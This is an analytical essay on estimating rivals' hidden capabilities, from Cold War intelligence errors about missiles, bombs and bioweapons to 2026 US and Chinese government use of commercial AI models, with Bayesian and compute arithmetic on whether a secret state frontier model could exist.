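The next scare began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Early in 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was mass-producing these missiles. A CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact (Parkinson and Potter, 1975, *Closing the Missile Gap*).

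The table compares three US forecasts of the number of launchers ready to fire with the numbers that analysts established later. One figure in the first row is for September 1961 rather than the middle of the year.

| Date | Forecast of February 1960 | Forecast of June 1961 | Forecast of September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 50–100 | 10–25 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
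| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The intelligence agencies disagreed about where the number would fall between 140 and 200, but according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, they all thought that more than 200 was unlikely.

Analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6, the missile it kept testing. But the SS-6 needed enormous support facilities and a super-cold fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to put very few into service and wait for a smaller missile. The tests continued, partly because the SS-6 was an excellent space rocket.

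By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and confirmed only the test range. The US Air Force thought there were others that American intelligence was missing. This was hard to refute, because U-2 spy planes had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. Two CIA officials, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, were less sure. They learned from American missile builders how much work a large missile force would involve, and Inlow estimated that it would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. An effort that big should have left traces even where no plane had flown.

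Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, describe the problem as one of proving a negative. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where missile sites were most likely. They had positively identified three sites, all under construction, and had found two more possible ones. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had also told them that the missile gap was a hoax.

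A rough calculation shows how much the satellites changed. A typical site had eight launchers, so 140 launchers would need about 18 sites. If the sites were scattered at random and pictures covered a fraction c of the likely area, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − c)¹⁸.

With a tenth of the area covered, the chance of finding none of 18 sites is 15%, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that there were no sites. With half covered, the chance is 1 in 262,144. The agencies had one possible working site, Plesetsk, but the chance of finding no more than one of the 18 is still about 1 in 14,000. Real sites are not scattered at random, so the true odds were less extreme. Even so, the Air Force's argument was reasonable in early 1960 and had become very weak by September 1961.

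The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) gives the revised count of 10 to 25 Soviet missile launchers and records the Air Force's dissent. The Air Force still believed there were about 50, partly because it took the Soviet Union's aggressive behaviour as a sign of real strength, but Khrushchev was bluffing. The other agencies were now much closer to the true number, and their forecast for mid-1963 was right.

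Bird and Bird blame some of the error on competition for funding. Each armed service thought that estimates of Soviet strength would affect its share of the defence budget. The Air Force, whose bombers and missiles would be needed to counter a Soviet build-up, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy gave lower figures, which also served their budget interests but were closer to the truth. Self-interest cannot explain the whole error, because even the lowest estimate in February 1960, 140 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, was too high. The United States sped up or started about a dozen weapons programmes after the Soviet successes of 1957, and it probably had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union from as early as 1959.

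### The NSA's quantum computer

Most computers store information as bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses *qubits*, which can be in a combination of both. A large enough quantum computer could quickly find the two prime numbers used to make an RSA key, and so read messages that are secure today. The NSA would like to have one, and before 2014 people often wondered whether it was close to building it.

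Rich and Gellman (2014), in *NSA seeks to build quantum computer*, used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was trying to build a quantum computer as part of a $79.7 million research programme called "Penetrating Hard Targets". The agency hoped to have full control of two qubits by the end of September 2013, but breaking encryption would take hundreds or thousands more. NSA staff thought they were level with laboratories funded by the European Union and the Swiss government.

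Other physicists had already gone further in some respects. In 2011 a team in Innsbruck had linked 14 qubits made from trapped ions. The NSA was working with semiconductors, a different and in some ways harder technology, so the numbers aren't fully comparable, but nothing in the documents suggests the agency was ahead. The leak may have missed a more secret project, since Rich and Gellman note that the full extent of the agency's research remains unknown.

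The story became exaggerated as other outlets repeated it. PBS NewsHour's *NSA aims to build quantum computer that could crack world's encryptions* (2014) described the NSA as putting nearly $80 million into building the machine, but that was the budget for the whole programme, which included other work. Someone who had heard only about the money and the shielded rooms could easily have concluded that the NSA was far ahead.

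### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American answer

Alarm about a rival's computers long predates language models. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build machines that would reason from stored facts and rules. The ministry called it the Fifth Generation because engineers divided earlier computers into four generations, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips.

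Early plans described computers that would understand speech and translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. The planners also wanted them to make 100 million to 1 billion *logical inferences* a second. An inference is a single step of reasoning, such as concluding that Moby Dick is a mammal because he is a whale and all whales are mammals.

By 1992 the Japanese government had spent more than $400 million on its Fifth Generation computer project. The project's machines had up to 512 processors and reached more than 100 million inferences a second, which met the lower target for speed. But they could not understand speech or translate nearly as well as the plans had described, and few companies wanted them. Ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper in the meantime, and they ran the programs that customers already had. The government eventually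 gave the project's software away.

The mistake was partly scientific. The planners expected faster reasoning to produce intelligence, but people still had to write down the facts and rules for the machine to reason with, and nobody managed to do that for everyday knowledge.

Other governments reacted long before the results were known. Britain started the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million. In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, published a plan called Strategic Computing in 1983. The agency proposed spending $600 million in the first five years and eventually spent about $1 billion over ten, more than twice as much as Japan spent. DARPA wanted the work for its own military reasons, but the Japanese project helped it win the money from Congress.

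DARPA promised the Army a vehicle that could drive itself, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help manage battles. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road at about 20 kilometres an hour, but it struggled with shadows and rough ground, and DARPA soon stopped work on it. The pilot's assistant never went into regular service. The Navy's project did better and produced planning software that Pacific Fleet staff used. DARPA's money also helped researchers build powerful new parallel computers, but it did not produce the general machine intelligence that the plan had aimed for.

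The sceptics were right to doubt Japan's ten-year timetable, but the goals were not impossible. Language models now translate better than the Japanese planners hoped, and driverless cars carry passengers in several cities. Engineers achieved this mostly with neural networks trained on large amounts of data, a method that was central to neither programme.

### Wu Dao 2.0

In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and worked with both text and images. Many news reports led with the parameter count and presented the model as a sign that China had overtaken the United States.

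Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model, so its total number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computing power went into training it, and an even poorer one to how good it was. Google had already shown this with its own mixture-of-experts models, the Switch Transformers, in January 2021. One version with 1.6 trillion parameters scored 87.7 on a reading comprehension test, while a version with only 395 billion parameters, which did more arithmetic for each token, scored 89.6.

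BAAI reported Wu Dao 2.0's size and also claimed that it matched or beat the best models on nine benchmarks. But each benchmark covered a particular skill, and several involved images. No independent laboratory seems to have published a broad comparison of the full model with GPT-3, which outside researchers had been testing since 2020 through OpenAI's paid service. So there is no good evidence that Wu Dao 2.0 was better than GPT-3 or much worse.

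BAAI later moved away from giant parameter counts. In 2023 its Wu Dao 3.0 included language models with just 7 billion and 33 billion parameters. But dismissing the people behind the project would have been a mistake, because Tang Jie, who led the work on Wu Dao, also co-founded the company now called Z.ai, whose GLM models are among the best open-weight models in 2026.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

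US intelligence also badly underestimated some capabilities. In July 1948 the CIA's director told President Truman that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* shows that he thought mid-1950 was only "remotely possible". The CIA repeated the forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

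Some predictions were even less accurate. According to War on the Rocks, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years to build an atomic bomb, and Truman thought it would never succeed.

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the error mainly to estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. The richest known ores were outside the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain had bought up much of the supply. Prewar surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little ore. Analysts concluded that its scientists could run only a very small reactor, and they based the rest of the timetable on how long the Manhattan Project had taken.

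They had strong evidence against this. From late 1946 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Papers from the plant showed that some of the calcium was going to a uranium factory near Moscow, and there was enough of it to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

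In June 1947 CIA analysts worked out that this much calcium pointed to two large reactors. But they kept their estimate of Soviet uranium ore and decided there was too little to run them. Soviet miners had been digging up usable uranium in the Urals since 1946. The calcium should have made the analysts doubt the old surveys behind their ore estimate.

Using the Manhattan Project's timetable to predict when the Soviet Union would build a bomb was also a mistake, because Soviet scientists already knew that a bomb would work and had information from spies inside the American project.

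The size of the error depends on which date one uses. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that he had been wrong by only "a few months". That is fair if one uses the earliest date he had thought possible, mid-1950, which was about ten months after the test. The date he had thought most probable, mid-1953, was wrong by almost four years.

The test did not stay secret for long. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on special filters. The detection system had already raised 111 false alarms (Burr, 2009), so scientists checked this one with more flights and tests of rainwater. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Three days earlier, CIA analysts who had not heard about the dust had again written that mid-1953 was the most probable date.

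### Weapons research behind civilian laboratories

A biological weapons programme is much harder to detect. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning these weapons. At about the same time, its leaders started a new programme that would use genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war (NDU Press, 2016).

Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in the Soviet bioweapons programme. The civilian ones worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and a pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. Spy satellites could photograph the buildings, but making vaccines takes much of the same equipment as making anthrax for weapons.

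One clue came in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military laboratory. American officials suspected an accident at the laboratory, but the Soviet authorities blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western intelligence learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain. According to The Guardian (2001), he described a network of secret laboratories with several thousand staff. In 1992, 20 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty, President Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had existed.

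American intelligence officers had meanwhile been spreading false information to make the Soviet Union believe that the United States was still secretly working on biological weapons after 1971. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, told the U.S. House of Representatives (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014) that Soviet intelligence never worked out where this research was supposed to be happening. He concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception had not influenced the Soviet decision to break the treaty.

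Soviet spies found no laboratories because none existed, but a programme with dozens of sites went mostly undetected by Western spies. An analyst who finds nothing therefore needs some idea of how likely the search was to succeed before drawing a conclusion.

### Why the record gives no error rate

Counting the cases would not reliably show how often a feared secret turns out to be real. Historians can study a case only after a government has declassified it or somebody has exposed it, and some kinds of case are disclosed more often than others.

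Known cases may make overestimates look more common than they were, because false alarms usually come to light when the predicted weapons fail to appear and someone asks why, while a missed programme can stay secret. Suppose, using invented figures, that governments overestimated ten rival programmes and completely missed another ten. If historians learn about nine of the false alarms but only three of the missed programmes, they will count three times as many overestimates as underestimates. Nobody knows the true figures.

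The Soviet biological programme might have stayed secret much longer if Pasechnik had not defected. Some secrets last for decades. Burr reports that in 2008 the CIA was still refusing to release much of its material about the Soviet bomb test of 1949.

Famous cases are also unrepresentative of estimates in general, because correct estimates cause no scandal. Few people remember that the agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 and that the actual number was 91. The same problem applies to technology announcements. Books discuss the Fifth Generation because it was a major disappointment, but hundreds of unremarkable research programmes have delivered roughly what they promised.

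The record still shows how mistakes can happen. The doubled bombers, for example, show that a staged display can fool experts, but not how often such displays do.

### Checking a new announcement

The easiest way to start judging a claimed capability is to look at what outsiders have seen. In 1955 they had seen some aircraft in the air and inferred the rest. For an AI model, the equivalent might be a video of a demonstration, a table of scores from the developer or a model that anyone can try. A video is the weakest evidence of the three, because viewers don't know how many attempts failed before the one shown.

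Budgets, chips, parameters and inferences per second are inputs, which limit what a developer could have built but don't show how well it works. A project with very few chips probably has not trained a frontier model from scratch, but many projects with impressive inputs have produced disappointing results. If an announcement gives only inputs, it is sensible to wait for a test.

Readers need to know who ran a test and on which model. Meta's score for Llama 4 came from real voters, but they were judging a version that Meta never released. The best results are those that outsiders can check, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

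Rumours of a hidden system are harder to test because the owner offers nothing to try. One can still ask what else would have to exist if the rumour were true, as Proctor and Inlow did with construction workers. A large secret training run would need chips, electricity and experienced staff. A lack of evidence for these means very little if nobody has looked. But if people have searched well and found nothing, anyone who replies that the secret must be very well kept is repeating the Air Force's mistake of 1961.

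Many people who talk about a rival's AI benefit if others believe them. A defence official may want a bigger budget, a company may want customers or lighter regulation, and a government may want to look strong. These motives are a good reason to look for a source with different interests, but they do not make the claims false. The Soviet biological weapons programme was real, even though Western defence ministries could use it to ask for money.

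Sceptical claims also need checking. The CIA was confident that the Soviet Union would not soon have a bomb because it seemed to lack an essential ingredient, and the agency kept believing this even when the calcium shipments suggested otherwise. People now make a similar argument about countries that cannot buy the best chips. They may be right, but they should be able to say what evidence would change their minds, such as chips arriving through other countries or a strong model trained with far less computing power than expected.

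## What AI do governments and their defence agencies have now?

US defence and intelligence agencies buy their language models from the same companies that serve the public. In 2026, leaks, a lawsuit and officials' remarks revealed much about these purchases, including how far the agencies can fall behind ordinary customers. China's armed forces have adapted models that anyone can download, and several smaller states have paid for models of their own.

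### Commercial models on military networks

A *classified network* is a government computer network that has no connection to the internet and may hold secret data. Anthropic says it was the first AI company to put frontier models on such networks, in June 2024 (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis of the tools that now run on the classified networks.

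The four contracts are worth at most $800 million in total, only slightly more than the estimated $700 million it would cost to rent the chips to train Grok 4 once. The Pentagon was paying the companies to adapt models they already had.

The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic, which would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the label on 25 September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

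The Pentagon replaced Claude with other commercial models. In May it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks, as ExecutiveGov reports. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude by September (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael thought the department had been wrong to rely on one model, because the leading developer can change from month to month. The Pentagon's choice of commercial replacements is some evidence that it had no frontier model of its own, since it could have used one here.

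Most staff use AI through GenAI.mil, a website that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Grok and ChatGPT were added on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for sensitive data but not classified data.

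One anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, though this is only one person's impression. The official blamed the software around the models. GenAI.mil did not let users connect a model to their email or build *agents*, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. So an agency can license a good model and still get much less out of it than a private customer does.

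### Too few of the right chips

A model on a classified network has to run on chips inside a classified data centre. In May 2026 the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could neither test nor use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because they were short of the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips those versions needed, according to a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

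The shortage was hard to fix quickly. Grace Blackwell systems need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. Classified data centres are separate from commercial ones and have stricter security, so Amazon, which runs most of the agencies' classified models, could not simply convert an ordinary site. The agencies could do some of the work on unclassified networks, but that would risk exposing secrets.

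The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy chips and build the infrastructure for them. Congress still had to agree, and in the meantime the administration was redirecting $800 million from other purposes. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, by the Financial Times' count. The request was

9 / 725 ≈ 1.2%

of that, or what the four companies would spend in four and a half days.

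Still, at the price per chip of Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, $9 billion would buy the equivalent of 180,000 H100s, more than enough to train Grok 4 in 100 days. But the agencies wanted the chips to run models that companies had already trained. An agency that secretly owned a modern cluster big enough to train a frontier model could have used a small part of it to run ChatGPT.

The shortage also fits what Gilbert Herrera, then the NSA's research director, told WIRED in March 2024. The interviewer asked whether the NSA might have secretly invented large language models first, as GCHQ had done with public-key cryptography. Herrera said the NSA could not have built them because it is not allowed to use Americans' data and did not have the money. He had heard that Microsoft was spending $10 billion a quarter on its computing platforms. He thought only the largest cloud companies, and perhaps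 governments that ignore privacy laws, could build such models.

Herrera's point about data is weaker than his point about money, since the NSA now uses models that companies trained on the web. Two years after the interview, the spy agencies' whole request for chips was less than what he had said Microsoft spent in a quarter.

### The NSA's dependence on Mythos

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but it kept using Anthropic's Mythos after the department had labelled the company a risk. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, approved the exception. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* reports that Mythos runs on older chips, which supposedly made it the only short-term solution for the NSA's classified networks. Officials were finalising a contract that would keep the model away from Americans' data. The contract left out the phrase "any lawful use",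 which the Pentagon had insisted on in its own negotiations.

Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, describes a report that the NSA was using Mythos to attack foreign computer systems and had about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Hacking is one of the NSA's specialities, so it is one of the first areas to check for a secret model. If the report is right, the NSA was letting outsiders into some of its most sensitive work to get help with a commercial model.

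Later that month, parts of the agency lost access to the next version, Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The government had also put export controls on Mythos 5 from 12 to 30 June. The NSA's access to its best-known hacking tool therefore depended on a supplier that other parts of the government were trying to restrict.

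Also in June, a US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). An agency with a better secret model would have had good reason to check those systems first. The finding is only modest evidence that no agency had done so, because two strong models can find different flaws and an agency with such a model might not be responsible for those systems.

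### Asking for all the models

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" on the market. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that the agency was in talks with developers, but that Kosiba would not say which models it used or whether any company had given it an unreleased one. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that the agency had a key role in the government's new programme for testing models.

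That programme comes from an executive order in June. Developers can volunteer to give federal officials access to a model with advanced hacking skills up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Under a separate directive, national security agencies must form deeper partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). In May, US Cyber Command, which shares a commander with the NSA, set up a task force to get commercial models onto the most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

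Some officials see better models than the public can use. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with five companies and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Companies also give it versions with weaker safeguards, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports. But CAISI tests models the companies have built. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that it has fewer technical staff and less computing power than the big technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

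Companies have even given the NSA new information about cryptography, its own speciality. On 2 December 2026 the agency urged the operators of national security systems to move to new kinds of encryption immediately. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some systems in current use. The headline overstates the evidence, since no company had publicly announced such a break. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports a joint statement by the NSA and two other government bodies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

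The NSA may already have known about some of these weaknesses and kept quiet so that it could exploit them. But it also has to protect American secrets. If it had known for years, it could have moved those secrets to safer encryption without waiting for the companies.

AI has surprised the defence establishment before. In January 2017 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, described the successes of neural networks since 2010 as "broad and unforeseen". The Federation of American Scientists reports that the panel saw no comparable progress towards general intelligence. Google researchers published the transformer architecture in June that year.

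### What "military-tuned" means

Officials and journalists often call the Pentagon's versions of commercial models "military-tuned" or "government-tuned". These terms cover several fairly ordinary changes and do not necessarily mean that the model is more powerful than the commercial version. The developer may install the model on an approved network, add and remove features, change what the model refuses to do, or fine-tune it on military examples.

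ChatGPT Mil, for instance, handles planning, policy, logistics and administration. Its main features, which commercial customers also have, are chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could set it up for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms.

Refusals matter more in a war, where a commercial model may refuse to help plan an attack. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports a request for "minimal refusal rates" in contract documents. OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whichever account is right, the clause, like the changes in Claude Gov, concerned what the model was permitted to do, not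 how capable it was.

### Training on classified data

Until 2026 the large commercial models on classified networks could read secret documents but were not trained on them. The Pentagon now wants companies such as OpenAI and xAI to train military versions on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

The company would place a copy of its model in an approved data centre and train it there on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with security clearance. Officials planned first to test how well the models did with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

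AFCEA's account of fine-tuning on classified libraries shows that the technique is not new. But MIT Technology Review, which broke the news of the plan, called it the first known sign that the developers of the large commercial models might train them this way. No one has publicly confirmed that they have started, but the work could well begin in secret, so the lack of an announcement is little evidence either way.

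The data may need a lot of preparation. In October 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, complained in a memo that outdated classification procedures were trapping vital data "in stovepipes". He ordered a pilot of AI tools for classifying documents, with a first version due within 180 days. The Air Force had already warned of high error rates and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, ExecutiveGov reports. At 500 words a page, that would be about 93 billion tokens, or 0.6% of what Meta used to train Llama 3. The Pentagon would also have to deal with the division of classified data into compartments.

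### Chinese military use of open models

Chinese military researchers have also built on models made by others. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 13B into a model called ChatBIT, meant for gathering and processing intelligence. They claimed it beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this.

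Meta had trained that version of Llama on a trillion tokens, which takes about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/270 of the estimated training compute for GPT-4. The Chinese team added only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta said its licence prohibited military use, but it had no practical way to stop anyone who had the files. Another paper described using Llama 2 to plan electronic interference with enemy aircraft systems.

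By 2025 the PLA's interest had moved to Chinese models. Reuters reviewed procurement records that year and found a dozen military tenders mentioning DeepSeek and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. This comparison measured speed, which is a poor guide to the quality of the assessments.

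These records are weaker evidence than the American ones. A tender shows only what a military office wanted to buy, and researchers with a secret frontier model would be unlikely to publish a paper about it. But the switch from Llama to DeepSeek fits an army that uses the best model it can easily get. DeepSeek gives the PLA a good Chinese model without the cost of training one.

### Models that states have paid for

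Some governments have openly funded general-purpose models. The results give some idea of what public programmes can do, though none has had a budget close to a leading AI company's.

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B in September 2023, about six months after GPT-4. The model had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 18% of the estimate for GPT-4. The institute used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. Falcon 180B was one of the best open-weight models at the time. It scored about 70% on MMLU, close to GPT-3.5 but well behind GPT-4's 86.4%. The institute's later Falcon models have been much smaller.

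Switzerland's Apertus came out two years later. Training it took more computing power than training Falcon had, but leading companies had increased theirs far more. On six basic tests of language understanding, the pre-trained model averaged 67.5%, about the same as the 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had come out 14 months earlier. Apertus had no training in long reasoning, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 a month before Apertus came out. The Swiss team wanted a fully open model that respected copyright, so it left out text from websites that had asked AI companies not to use their pages, but a secret agency might include such text.

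South Korea set a more ambitious goal in August 2025, when its government chose five teams, led by companies such as LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to build national models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. LG's first entry, K-EXAONE, scored 32 on the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in use in January 2026, when the leader, GPT-5.2, scored about 50. That month the government dropped Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, because its model included a trained component from Alibaba's Qwen and the rules required teams to build their models from scratch.

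| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the largest known run at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (Abu Dhabi) | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 18% (GPT-4) |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | 6 × 10²⁴ | Just over 1% (Grok 4) |
| K-EXAONE (South Korea) | Around January 2026 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% (Grok 4) |

The figure for K-EXAONE is low partly because it uses only 23 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token. All three projects produced useful models, but they were far below the frontier.

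### Would a secret model show?

Everything above describes AI that somebody has disclosed, and an agency with a much better model would try to hide it. The public record is still evidence about whether such a model exists, unless agencies with and without one are equally likely to behave as these have. We can use *Bayes' rule* to work out how much any difference in likelihood matters.

Call the secret model S and the observed buying and borrowing of commercial models E. Then

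P(S given E) = P(E given S) × P(S) / [P(E given S) × P(S) + P(E given no S) × P(no S)].

Suppose that before looking at the purchases, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a US agency has a better secret model. They think an agency with such a model would have a 0.1 chance of buying and borrowing as the agencies have done, and an agency without one would have a 0.8 chance. These numbers are only illustrative. They give

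0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.01 / 0.73 ≈ 1.4%.

The purchases are eight times as likely if there is no secret model as if there is one, so they lower the probability of a secret model from 10% to 1.4%. Someone who started at 50% would end at 11%.

The result depends heavily on the first 0.1. An agency with a secret model might still buy commercial ones to avoid suspicion. If it bought them just as an agency without a secret model would, the purchases would not be evidence either way. A different agency might also have the model and keep it from the buyers. If that is as likely as the buyers having it themselves, the chance of seeing these purchases when a secret model exists is the average of 0.1 and 0.8, or 0.45.

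| Assumption | Chance of these purchases if a secret model exists | Chance of a secret model after seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| The purchases meet a real need | 0.1 | 1.4% |
| They are partly cover | 0.4 | 5.3% |
| Another agency is equally likely to have the model | 0.45 | 5.9% |
| They are perfect cover | 0.8 | 10% |

Even in the last row, the probability only stays the same. Buying commercial AI might not be evidence against a secret model, but it is hard to see why it would be evidence for one.

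An agency hiding better AI might give its office staff commercial chatbots as cover, but it would have less reason to bring a company's engineers into its hacking operations or seek special permission to keep a blacklisted supplier. Cover also works only if outsiders can see it, yet the White House condemned the leak about the chip shortage, and the Pentagon released its contracts only after a lawsuit.

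Applying the factor of eight again for every new report would be a mistake, though, because the reports are not independent. Applying it three times, for the contracts, the chip request and the use of Mythos, would reduce the 10% to about 0.02%. But all three would be explained if the agencies have no frontier model of their own, and they could also all be part of an elaborate deception.

A secret AI project at another agency is harder to dismiss. Governments often hide secret programmes from some of their own agencies, so the NSA's purchases reveal little about a project that the NSA has never heard of. Such a project would still need its own chips, electricity and researchers, but the agencies' purchases of commercial models are poor evidence about whether those exist.

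## Could a crash state programme overtake the companies, and could it stay hidden?

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have bought their commercial AI out of fairly ordinary budgets. A government that treated AI as the United States once treated the Moon landings could spend far more. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI that the largest training run such a project could complete by the end of 2027 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 400 times as much as Grok 4's training.

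### What Apollo's share of the economy would buy

At the peak of the Apollo programme, NASA spent about 0.8% of US GDP. In the economy of 2025 that would be $244 billion a year, twice as much as the Manhattan Project's peak share. Berg and Ho assume that the project spends $244 billion a year for three years and puts 80% of it into hardware. In the first year each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, and chips then improve by 30% a year. After three years the project would own

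0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second,

or the equivalent of about 17 million H100s. In a run of 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would deliver

1.7 × 10²² × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The 2 at the end assumes that the project trains with 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers used for the usual speed figure.

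Berg and Ho made a second estimate by extending the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers. This gave 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The FLOP figure looks too high, because with the same utilisation and number format as before, 27 million chips deliver about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is close to the headline figure.

The second method counts the chips that companies were going to buy anyway and puts them under one owner, with no government money added. If the largest run grew fourfold a year from Grok 4, it would reach 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. The national project's run would be 12 times larger, a lead of about 1.8 years. Berg and Ho estimate that merging the companies' computing power alone would make the largest run four to five times bigger. At fourfold growth a year, that accounts for at least one of the 1.8 years.

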